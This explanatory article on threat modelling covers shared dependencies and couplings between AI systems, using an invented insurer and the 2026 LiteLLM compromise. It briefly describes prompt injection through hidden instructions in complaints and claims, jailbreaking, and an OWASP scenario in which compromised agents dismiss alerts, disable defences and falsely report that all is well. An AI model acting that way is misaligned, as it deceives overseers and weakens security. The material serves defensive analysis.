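# Shared dependencies and hidden couplings between AI systems in threat modelling

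## What it means for AI systems to be coupled

Shared dependencies and hidden couplings between AI systems are links that let one fault or attack affect several systems that look separate. Two companies may buy chatbots from different vendors that both send every question to the same language model in the same data centre, possibly without either company knowing. These links matter to anyone who relies on one AI system to keep working when another fails, or to catch another's mistakes. Most of the concepts predate modern AI and come from reliability engineering and from research on power grids, railways and other infrastructure, where failures also tend to occur together.

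### Threat models, dependencies and failure domains

A *threat model* is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and how. For example, an entry for a customer-service chatbot might describe a customer hiding instructions in a complaint, which the chatbot follows, revealing another customer's address in its reply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review prepared for governments with help from more than 100 experts, lists threat modelling among the prominent ways of identifying AI risks and gives Meta and Anthropic as examples of companies that use it.

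A *dependency* is something a system needs to work correctly, such as a supplier, a software library, a dataset, a computing site or a person. A *shared dependency* is one that two or more systems have in common, whether or not their owners know it.

*Coupling* is the wider term, and covers any link through which the state of one system changes the chance that another fails. Sometimes the first failure helps cause the second, and sometimes it is only evidence that the second is likely. For example, if two chatbots use the same hosted model, an outage of the first does not affect the second, but anyone who sees the first go down should expect the second to be down too.

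A *failure domain* is the set of systems that one fault can take down together. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, defines it as a resource or group of resources that can fail independently of others. A single virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) is a failure domain, and so is a whole region of data centres. Customers who spread copies of an application over several failure domains can get better availability than any one of them offers. The boundaries of a failure domain depend on the fault. Two copies of a chatbot in different regions are in separate failure domains if the fault is a fire, but in the same one if it is a defect in the model that both copies run.

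### Why independence matters

Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of days. If nothing links them, they fail together on 0.01% of days (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or roughly once in 27 years. If every failure of both comes from a single shared supplier, they fail together on 1% of days, or one day in 100. Each system's own record looks the same in both cases, so an analyst can't determine which case applies by testing the systems separately. Most real pairs presumably fall in between, and reliability engineers have formulas for those cases.

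Asking several models a question and taking the majority answer relies on the same multiplication. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) describes a test of this on legal questions. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and every model was wrong on the other 1.6%. Fifteen models with independent errors would all miss the same question about 0.003% of the time, even if each was wrong half the time. A majority vote of the fifteen scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of the shared errors may come from questions that are hard for any model, or from a faulty answer key, rather than from similarities in how the models were built, but the cause makes no difference to a user who relies on the vote.

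### Three ways of failing together

In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail because of one shared cause. For example, a hospital's appointment bot and a bank's document reader call the same hosted model, and both stop when the provider installs a faulty update. The hospital and the bank have no connection to cut, so the only remedies are to fix the provider's fault or to have an alternative to the provider.

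A *cascade* is a series of failures in which each helps cause the next. For example, a translation model renders "fifteen boxes" as "fifty boxes", an ordering agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions) buys fifty, and a forecasting model trained on past orders then recommends buying more. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives the usual definition: a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component of a second one fail, which disrupts the second. Dobson adds in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that the series of failures weakens the network, making further failures more and more likely. Because the failures happen in order, someone can stop a cascade between steps, in this case by checking large orders before the agent places them.

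*Correlated error* means that different models make the same mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Nobody gets an alert, because every system is still running. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the Colombian law questions, failing models gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But that alone is an unlikely explanation for one pair in the Helm data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer. Their answers matched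 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

These patterns can overlap. Models may make the same mistake because of a common cause, such as learning from the same flawed data, and one provider's outage can set off a different cascade at each of its customers.

### Four kinds of link

Common-cause failure, cascade and correlated error describe how systems fail. To find the links between systems before anything fails, an analyst needs a way to classify those links. The most widely used classification comes from a 2001 paper by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly, *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, whose examples include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's power crisis. It has four classes, and Penn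 State World Campus reprints their definitions in a course on health-care infrastructure. The AI cases in the table are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

| Class | What makes the link | Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's example | An AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | One system needs the material output of another | A railway carries coal to a power plant, and the plant supplies the railway | A data centre that runs AI models needs electricity and cooling water from local utilities |
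| Cyber | One system needs information that arrives over a network | Computerised control systems run power grids and direct railcars | A coding agent needs responses from a model that another company hosts |
| Geographic | One local event can change the state of both | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge | Two competing AI services rent space in one building, and a fire stops both |
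| Logical | Any other mechanism, often human decisions | Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers on to the roads, and traffic jams follow | One chatbot has an outage, its users move to a competitor, and the rush overloads the competitor |

One link can belong to several classes. *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of gas and water pipes under the same street. The pipes have a geographic link because they are close together, and rules about spacing and how repair crews must work add a logical link.

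The scheme needs some adjustment before an analyst can use it for AI. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly wrote about *inter*dependencies, in which each side affects the other, but such mutual links are rare. CIPedia's *Interdependency* cites two empirical studies of infrastructure incidents, from 2011 and 2021, that hardly ever found them. AI supply chains look similar. A small firm's chatbot depends on its model provider, but losing the firm would barely affect the provider. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, treat an interdependency as two one-way dependencies and start by analysing each. The one-way dependency seems the right unit of analysis for AI too.

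According to CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency*, one published model of infrastructure dependencies leaves out the geographic class because it is really common-cause failure. Rinaldi and his co-authors come close to conceding this in their bridge example, where they note that neither the traffic nor the power line affects the messages in the cable. All three are exposed to whatever happens to the bridge. The objection looks correct as classification, but the class is still worth keeping as a reminder to check physical location, because an analyst who follows only supply contracts will not ask which building the servers are in.

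Most of the criticism has fallen on the logical class, which covers whatever the other three leave out. Yu and colleagues call it a residual, catch-all concept and complain that it lumps together the shifting behaviour of crowds and deliberately written rules. They imagine city planners asking about a subway's logical links, where business staff would talk about passenger demand, operators about timetables and station staff about fare evasion. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) found that analysts had put such links into a general category of "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments.

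### Where shared people fit

This weakness matters for AI because some of the most consequential shared dependencies are people. One contractor may hold administrator passwords for two companies' AI systems, or one evaluator may have tested both systems before release. The contractor's work is not a material output, the evaluator's judgement does not travel over a network the way a model's responses do, and both people can work from anywhere, so the link can only be classed as logical. But the definition of a logical link requires each system's state to depend on the other's, and here both systems depend on a third party instead. Lewis and Petit describe logical connections as strategic decisions, mostly about managing staff and money, which is somewhat closer but still a poor description of a contractor holding a password.

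A person can also couple two systems through more than one path. If a thief steals the contractor's password, the link behaves like a cyber one, and the thief can enter both systems on the same night. If the contractor misunderstands how to configure a safety filter, both systems acquire the same flaw without any theft or contact between them. It is simpler to list the person as a shared dependency and record separately what each system needs from them, whether access, judgement or working hours.

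### Accidents and attacks

Everything so far applies to both accidents and attacks, which start differently but can look identical in their later stages. Dobson describes cascading as the main way either one grows from a small failure into a widespread failure of infrastructure.

Accidental faults don't depend on how many systems they would affect. A disk wears out at the same rate whether it serves one chatbot or a thousand, so past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones. But attackers choose their targets, and they have far more reason to target a component that a thousand systems share than one that serves a single system. The shared component's failure is then no longer a random event with a stable rate. A software library could run for ten years without a serious fault and still be the most likely target for tampering next year because so many systems have come to rely on it.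 Attackers can also time their attacks to disable a system and its backup on the same day, so the 0.01% in the earlier calculation does not apply when someone is trying to make both fail.

Coupling also affects the value of redundancy. A second copy of a model on a second server protects well against a server failure but hardly at all against a malicious input, since an input that defeats one copy will usually defeat the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that if many agents run on a few similar models, those models become critical nodes in the network, and the agents are liable to share security vulnerabilities, biases and ways of failing.

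Sharing a component makes a successful attack more damaging, but it may also make one less likely, because a provider with a thousand customers can pay for a security team that none of them could afford alone. Which effect is larger will vary by component, and for an attack that has not happened yet, there is no failure rate to use in comparing them.

### Reliance on a small number of models

Bengio and colleagues argue that, across AI as a whole, "widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure". A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone is enough to stop everything that relies on it. They observe that a few models, mostly from the United States and China, now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, with billions of users in total. A fault in one model can therefore reach all the applications built on it, in several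 sectors at once. They add that models which appear independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a section on market concentration and single points of failure among its systemic risks. It noted that little research existed on predicting or mitigating such failures in AI. The narrower 2026 edition covers the subject in a short passage in its risk management chapter, as one of the challenges of designing institutions.

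That passage cites seven works for its main claims. One is a Partnership on AI document on the impacts of foundation models, one is a taxonomy of systemic risks, and two are about whether different models come to represent the world alike. The other three are about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. A central worry in that literature is that the same applicant gets rejected everywhere, which is much closer to correlated error than to an outage. The passage gives no failure rates and describes no incident in which a fault in one model spread through several sectors.

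Other research gives firmer support to the suggestion that independent models may converge. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after controlling for shared company and architecture. The claim that a fault could cross several sectors at once is a plausible inference from the structure of the market, but someone writing a threat model for a particular hospital or bank would still have to find out which of its systems use the same model.

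## What standard threat models leave out

Standard threat-modelling methods find some couplings and overlook others. To see which, take an invented insurer that runs three AI systems.

| System | What it does | Main model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims triage | Sorts new claims and decides which need a fraud check | Provider A | None |
| Fraud checker | Looks for signs of fraud before the insurer pays | Provider B | None |
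| Customer agent | Answers policyholders and updates their claims | Provider A | Provider B |

All three systems call their models through one gateway library, which sends each request to the right provider and switches the customer agent to B when A stops responding. Two engineers hold every deployment key, so either can change what any of the systems runs. The insurer can find these shared dependencies in its own records, but not the fact that A and B rent capacity in the same data centre.

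### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows a system's programs, the places where it stores data and the routes data takes. The analyst marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's, and checks each boundary against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. These are spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). *STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the list to machine learning, so that tampering includes contaminating the training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, or using prompts to get around a model's restrictions. After listing the threats at each boundary, the analyst draws attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and picks defences according to a risk score.

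At the insurer, an analyst can identify useful threats at the boundary between the gateway and provider A: someone could tamper with A's answers, or A could stop answering. If one diagram covers all three systems, the analyst will also see that two of them depend on A and two on B.

The gateway library may not appear in the diagram, though, because the diagram shows data moving between programs and a library is code inside each one. The deployment keys are also missing, because claims data never passes through them. An analyst can fix both omissions by drawing the gateway as a separate program and adding the route by which new code reaches each system. But if three teams each draw their own system, the gateway will be in every diagram and nobody will notice that it is the same one. A diagram with a wider boundary solves these problems.

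STRIDE itself has a different weakness, because the analyst considers threats one at a time. Outages at provider A and provider B get separate entries. Each looks tolerable for the customer agent because the other provider can take over, and no step requires the analyst to consider both outages happening at the same time.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) describes STRIDE as poorly equipped for AI agents and adds a seventh category for agent-specific attacks. It also introduces software that uses AI models to list threats from a system diagram. These additions should identify more threats for each component in the diagram, but they can't add components that the diagram omits.

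### ATLAS and the OWASP list

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. An analyst picks out the techniques that would work against the system being modelled. For the insurer, these would include hiding instructions in a claim document, logging in with a stolen key and compromising a supplier such as the maker of the gateway library.

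ATLAS excludes accidents by design, so it doesn't cover a fire at the data centre or a botched gateway update. It catalogues what attackers do, not how a particular organisation has arranged its systems. A stolen key therefore counts as the same technique whether it opens one system or three. ATLAS has no system boundary that the analyst could widen to fix this, so the analyst needs a map of the insurer's systems from another source.

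In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents. The eighth is cascading failures, which OWASP defines by the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", as quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*. SC Media reports that the symptoms include rapid spread and spread between tenants (customers who share one service).

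This entry points an analyst directly to one of the insurer's problems, in which triage marks a staged car accident as routine, the claim skips the fraud check, and the customer agent tells the claimant that the money is on its way. Henderson and Nagpal's October 2025 draft of the entry, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, describes a scenario similar to the theft of an engineer's key. An attacker obtains credentials that several security agents share. One agent then dismisses real alerts, another switches off defences, and a third reports that all is well. Henderson and Nagpal also warn that agents can connect to new tools and other agents while they run, which creates links that the designers never mapped.

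TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the supply-chain entry as covering compromised tools, prompts, plugins and agents. A faulty gateway update with no attacker behind it doesn't fit that entry, because nobody has compromised anything. It doesn't fit the cascade entry either, because it is a common-cause failure, as is a power cut at the data centre. On these definitions, the list covers attacks on a shared supplier and errors that spread between systems, but not accidental failures with a common cause.

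One of the draft's recommended controls also assumes independence. A second agent must approve critical decisions before the first can act on them, but Henderson and Nagpal do not require the two agents to run on different models.

The entry on cascading failures addresses an earlier complaint. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which appeared four months before the list, criticises OWASP's older list for language-model applications because it treats vulnerabilities in isolation and cannot represent behaviour that emerges among several agents. There is less evidence from real incidents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name an example for six of the ten entries, but not for cascading failures.

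### Hazard analysis with control loops

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in the aviation, rail and car industries. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the work into four steps. First, the analyst decides which losses to prevent, where the system's boundary lies and which hazards matter. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Third, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, giving it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause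 each of these.

If the gateway never gives the command to move the customer agent from A to B, policyholders get no answers while A is down. But giving the command may be worse. Suppose the insurer's contract with B caps requests per minute, and the fraud checker already uses most of the allowance. The customer agent's traffic uses up the rest, and the fraud checker's requests start to fail. An outage at A has then disrupted all three systems, including one that never used A. No attacker is involved and every component is doing what its designers intended, so an analyst working from STRIDE, ATLAS or the OWASP list would have little reason to look for this failure.

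Feedback can also fail. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing research, Google's reliability engineers describe a 2021 outage. A program that trims unused computing quotas received wrong figures for one critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told it was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. The insurer's gateway has a similar weakness if it switches to B without any measure of B's spare capacity.

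An STPA diagram would show the two engineers as controllers of all three systems, but it would probably leave out the data centre. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over, and the insurer has no control over its providers' landlord. They also stress that the diagram is functional, with lines that represent information such as commands and feedback. Two providers can share a building without sending each other either.

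An analyst using STPA can work around this by listing "the insurer has no way to decide claims without a hosted model" as a hazard and assuming, as the worst outside condition, that A and B are both down, without knowing why. The insurer will then prepare a manual procedure that works whatever the cause. It still won't know how likely a joint outage is, or that moving one provider's work to another building would make it less likely.

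### Safety frameworks and the EU code

The companies that build the models also do threat modelling, and they know things about their hosting that the insurer doesn't. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that determine how a company develops and releases a model. Some mention using expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting to identify hazards, but none describes a systematic method. Each threshold applies to a single model, so A and B could both stay below every threshold and still fail at the same time. This evidence is indirect because Mylius studied how developers look for hazards, not links between developers, and the frameworks he cites date from 2024 and 2025.

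The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the EU's AI Act, has a wider scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. The code's drafters expected this part to cover only 5 to 15 providers. It applies to models, not AI systems, and signatories assess the systemic risks "stemming from the model". But they also recognise that they should consider other software the model may be built into, where they can reasonably foresee it, and cooperate with downstream companies. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

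Under this approach, provider A might well record that many insurers would be stuck without its model. A fire that stops both provider A and provider B fits poorly, because neither provider's model caused it. The code starts from one model and extends to the businesses that use it, but much less clearly to other developers. It also recommends that signatories share evaluation methods and infrastructure for efficiency, which encourages a new link between developers.

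### Auditing what happens between components

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that audits don't track how components change one another's behaviour. Some audits test a model, or test one component, such as a safety filter, while everything else stays fixed. Others test a finished application from the outside. Neumann and Singh call the build-up of these effects a cascade, using the word more broadly than usual because nothing has to fail.

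In one example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Tests of each component on its own could easily miss this escalation.

Such effects are hard to trace, partly because components blend together and partly because each company sees only what it manages. Open model weights give only limited help, since the software around the model can remain closed. The chain can also change from one request to the next, especially when agents choose their own tools. With the insurer's fallback, for example, the customer agent runs on B only while A is down, so someone could have tested A's model, B's model and the agent on A without ever testing the agent on B with instructions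 written for A.

Neumann and Singh propose, as research directions, that auditors trace data and changes at each handover, vary the configuration, and check that safety components still work in combination. They support this with a brief survey of the auditing literature and worked illustrations, but no trial audit to show that their approach finds more than existing ones. The approach would also find the gateway more readily than the data centre, because A and B don't pass each other any data in the data centre.

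Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *SoK*, a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure. They write that classifying threats by attack type, attacker or stage of development doesn't clearly account for how failures spread between organisations. They imagine a power-grid operator whose AI assistant draws on a document that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, a hurried operator accepts it, and neighbouring systems come under strain. An ordinary classification would cover the altered document and the misled operator, but not why one bad recommendation affected other systems. The review also identifies a "scope gap" in research, where test set-ups usually have clear limits while real operators share AI components and depend on other sectors.

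The case that ordinary threat models neglect propagation across systems is stronger than the case that such propagation is common. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with propagation, the fewest for any of their five headings. (One source could count under several.) They call the evidence on propagation "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to the difficulty of observing cascades between sectors. Their search may also have lowered the count, since its keywords included no term for cascades or interdependence. They warn that the counts measure what people have written about, not how often incidents occur, and they conclude only that AI "plausibly" adds new routes for failures to spread.

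### Widening the scope, and what it costs

Defenders of the standard methods can fairly reply that these methods can represent couplings if the analyst draws the boundary widely enough. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists "interactions between systems" among the causes of harm that STPA can help anticipate. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and finds potential sources of harm in a system's development as well as its operation, which would bring in the insurer's engineers. The geographic class from infrastructure analysis covers the data centre.

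This reply seems right about what the methods can represent, but it doesn't account for the gaps in ATLAS or the OWASP list, which have nothing to do with the boundary. It is weaker as a prediction of what analysts will find, because someone who follows Leveson and Thomas's advice on boundaries will leave out the data centre. No method can supply facts the analyst lacks, so at best it prompts the analyst to ask for them.

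STPA seems to require a manageable amount of labour. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. The analysis would probably have prevented those incidents if Google had done it beforehand. The later USENIX article reports that each analysis takes weeks of engineering work and that hundreds of scenarios were found. It also gives a reason to move away from data-flow diagrams, which are nearly always incomplete or out of date at Google's scale. These are Google's own assessments of a method it has adopted, and it has had to adjust that method. In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers discuss adapting pure STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

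Google could inspect the systems it analysed, but the insurer can't inspect A or B. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes buyers who can see little or nothing of what an AI product depends on. They may lack the bargaining power to demand this information, and each supplier can reasonably answer that it is only one of many in the supply chain. For most organisations, this lack of access is probably a bigger obstacle than the hours of work.

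The amount of work also depends on what the analyst is looking for. If each of the insurer's three systems has ten dependencies, finding the shared ones means putting thirty entries in one list and looking for duplicates, which takes an afternoon if the entries are accurate. Finding interactions, such as the fallback that starves the fraud checker, means considering combinations, and thirty different items form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. It makes sense to look for shared dependencies everywhere, but to look for interactions only where they involve fallbacks, systems that check one another or anything that can stop a payment.

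### Questions to add to a threat model

An insurer that already uses STRIDE or a similar method can keep it and add these questions. It can accept "unknown" as an answer, as long as someone follows it up.

- Which suppliers, libraries, datasets, sites and people appear under more than one system? The insurer can already name A, B, the gateway library and the two engineers. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components, would supply some of the rest.
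- Where does each provider run its models, and whose building is it? Only A and B can answer this, and the insurer has the best chance of getting an answer before it renews a contract.
- What else uses each fallback, and can the fallback carry both loads? The insurer should test this when the fraud checker is busy.
- Who can change more than one system, and what could a stolen key or an honest mistake do to all of them in one evening?
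- Where one system checks another, what do the two have in common? Triage and the fraud checker use different providers but share the gateway and the engineers, and perhaps an outside testing firm.
- If a system gives wrong answers without going down, which systems use those answers next, and who would notice?
- Which new tools or agents can a system connect to while it runs, without anyone's approval?
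- How would staff decide urgent claims if every hosted model stopped at once?
- Who supplied each of these answers, and when? A provider can move to another data centre without telling its customers, so last year's answer may be wrong.

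## Mapping shared software, vendors and infrastructure

To answer most of these questions, an organisation needs a map of what its AI systems rely on. The map is a graph in which every system, supplier, library and site is a *node*, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it depends on. An analyst can build one in five steps.

1. List the AI systems. Include fallbacks, trial projects that staff have come to depend on, and AI features inside ordinary software, such as a summary button in an email program.
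2. For each system, list what it needs to run, then what its owners need to update it. Running takes model providers, libraries, data sources and computing sites. Updating takes a registry that supplies new versions, tools that build and test them, and keys that authorise a release.
3. Ask each supplier the same questions, then its suppliers. An *nth-party supplier* is a supplier's supplier, at any depth, with whom the user has no contract. Where nobody can answer, add a node called "unknown" so that the gap stays visible.
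4. Merge duplicate names. A provider may appear under its company name on an invoice, under a web address in a traffic log and under a reseller's name in a contract.
5. Start from each system in turn, follow every arrow to its end and mark each node on the way. A node with marks from two or more systems is a shared dependency.

If R(s) is the set of nodes that system s reaches, then systems s and t share the nodes in R(s) ∩ R(t). A computer can do the last step in moments, so nearly all the work and errors occur in the first four steps.

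If an analyst wrongly merges two companies with similar names, the map shows a shared dependency that doesn't exist, and someone will probably notice when they look into it. Failing to merge two names for the same company is harder to catch, because the map omits a real shared dependency and nobody has a reason to look for it.

Every supplier eventually depends on basics such as electricity and copper, so tracing suppliers has no natural end. It is sensible to stop when further findings would no longer change a decision. For example, if a national blackout would close the insurer's own offices, the insurer gains little from learning that both model providers use the national grid.

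### What to record on each link

Each link needs three details: what passes along it, how soon a failure would affect the insurer, and how long a replacement would take. An arrow alone doesn't show whether the insurer could manage without a supplier for a month or would miss it within seconds. The entries below are invented.

| Link | What passes along it | When the insurer would feel a failure | Time to replace |
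|---|---|---|---|
| Claims triage → provider A | Claim text one way, sorting decisions the other | Within seconds | Six weeks, mostly for retesting |
| Customer agent → provider A | Policyholders' questions and the answers | Within seconds, unless B takes over | Under a minute, if B has room |
| All three systems → gateway library | Every request, and the keys to both providers' accounts | At once if it crashes, perhaps never if it leaks | Two months |
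| Gateway library → package registry | New versions of the library | At the next update | One day, from a saved copy |

Provider A appears twice with very different replacement times, which is why the table records these facts for each link rather than for each supplier. The gateway row has two timing entries because a crash and a leak are different failures of the same link.

The map should record the access each connection gives as well as the data it carries. If a tool runs on a machine that also holds the keys for publishing software, whoever controls the tool may be able to take the keys. One of the LiteLLM compromises began this way. The risk is easy to miss when the tool only reads code and prints warnings, because it looks harmless on a map and losing it for a day would disrupt almost nothing.

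### Bills of materials

The best starting point for mapping shared software is the product's bill of materials. Two widely used formats are SPDX, which grew out of efforts to track software licences, and CycloneDX, which OWASP developed with security in mind. Both can now describe AI models and datasets as well as ordinary code.

The latest general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies. It replaces a 2021 version that asked only for top-level dependencies. A bill should now cover every component, including those that other components depend on. It should also give each component's alternate names and all its known identifiers, which makes duplicates much easier to merge. Where information is missing, the bill should indicate whether it is unknown or withheld, so that an analyst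 can tell whether to press the supplier for it or look elsewhere.

The guidance creates no new legal requirements and adds no fields specific to AI. It is weakest on hosted services, which is how most companies use large models. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published those fields in a separate document in May. It groups them into seven clusters: information about the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The models cluster includes lineage, meaning the earlier model from which a developer fine-tuned or distilled the current one. Lineage could show that two chatbots with different names and vendors come from the same model. The system cluster includes the outside services that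 a system calls, and the datasets cluster includes where data came from and which other datasets it derives from.

These elements are voluntary too. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the guidance from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents them as what users can reasonably expect from a supplier and says they will probably change as the technology does. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM is not enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

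The seven clusters omit information needed to find shared infrastructure. The infrastructure cluster lists software and links to a list of hardware, but it has no field for the building that houses the hardware or the company that runs the building. A provider could complete every field without telling its customer about a shared site.

### Traffic, contracts and public records

The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on its author's honesty and care. Network traffic is a useful check because it shows which outside addresses an organisation's computers contact. It can reveal that a tool sends text to an undeclared model provider. But it usually shows only the first company in the chain, since a provider's public address rarely identifies the company whose machines do the computing. It also misses connections that aren't made during monitoring. For example, the insurer's customer agent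 would show no traffic to provider B until provider A failed or someone tested the fallback.

Contracts name the supplier, the service and sometimes the country where the supplier processes data. They contain much less about subcontractors, and free software usually has no contract beyond a standard licence. Securities filings can reveal some large relationships between listed companies, but firms write them for investors. American accounting rules, for example, require a listed company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. An insurer's account with a model provider would be far too small to appear in a filing.

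*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani and colleagues, mapped AI dependencies from public information. It recorded 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them, including the dependence of Microsoft's Bing search engine on OpenAI's GPT-4. The project showed that an outsider could trace a good deal of the market from announcements and papers, at least for well-known products. The map is now mostly of historical interest because the market has changed so much. Maps of this kind also cannot include companies' private systems or unannounced links.

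### Registers that supervisors can compare

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union have to do some of this mapping by law. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Supervisors collect these registers, partly to designate critical suppliers.

The register's standard form is close to what an analyst would want. It requires an official identifier for each supplier and its ultimate parent company, which resolves many duplicate names. It records which business function a service supports, how quickly the firm would need to recover that function and how easily it could replace the supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, it also lists the subcontractors that effectively underpin them, ranked by their place in the chain.

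The register is based on contracts, though, so it omits free libraries that developers install from the internet. The form records location as the country where the supplier stores and processes data, so two providers listed under the same country might be in one building or several hundred kilometres apart.

Supervisors can compare registers from many firms, which no single firm can do. If forty insurers each list a different chatbot vendor, and all forty vendors list the same subcontractor, only someone with all the registers can see the shared dependency. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, took up this problem in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report includes a case study of dependence on third parties for generative AI and proposes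 indicators for authorities to track, including how critical a service is, how concentrated its providers are and how easily firms could replace it.

The Board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, and that gaps in data and the lack of common definitions held them back. Without common definitions, one bank can report a fraud detector as AI while another reports the same tool as ordinary software, and a supervisor adding up their dependencies gets a wrong total even though neither bank made a mistake. The report is best read as a plan for measurement, since it doesn't map which firms share which models.

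### March 2026: a scanner reaches LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library and server that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface, much like the insurer's gateway. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, reports LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, by different routes.

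The first route began with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build, which tests and packages each new version. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script always installed the latest version of Trivy. After attackers compromised Trivy, LiteLLM's build therefore fetched the compromised version.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two other weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner did not need those credentials but could access them. On 24 March the attackers used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which Python developers install packages. These versions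 collected passwords and keys from the computers on which they were installed.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned people who had received the library through another package, such as a framework for building agents. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, of which 2,054 (88%) had version rules loose enough to accept the malicious releases. FutureSearch didn't trace packages that depend on those packages, so the full reach was larger.

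Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the server, were safe in March because the image's build *pinned* its dependencies, meaning it named exact versions instead of accepting the newest.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, from the first upload at 10:39 UTC to quarantine at 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

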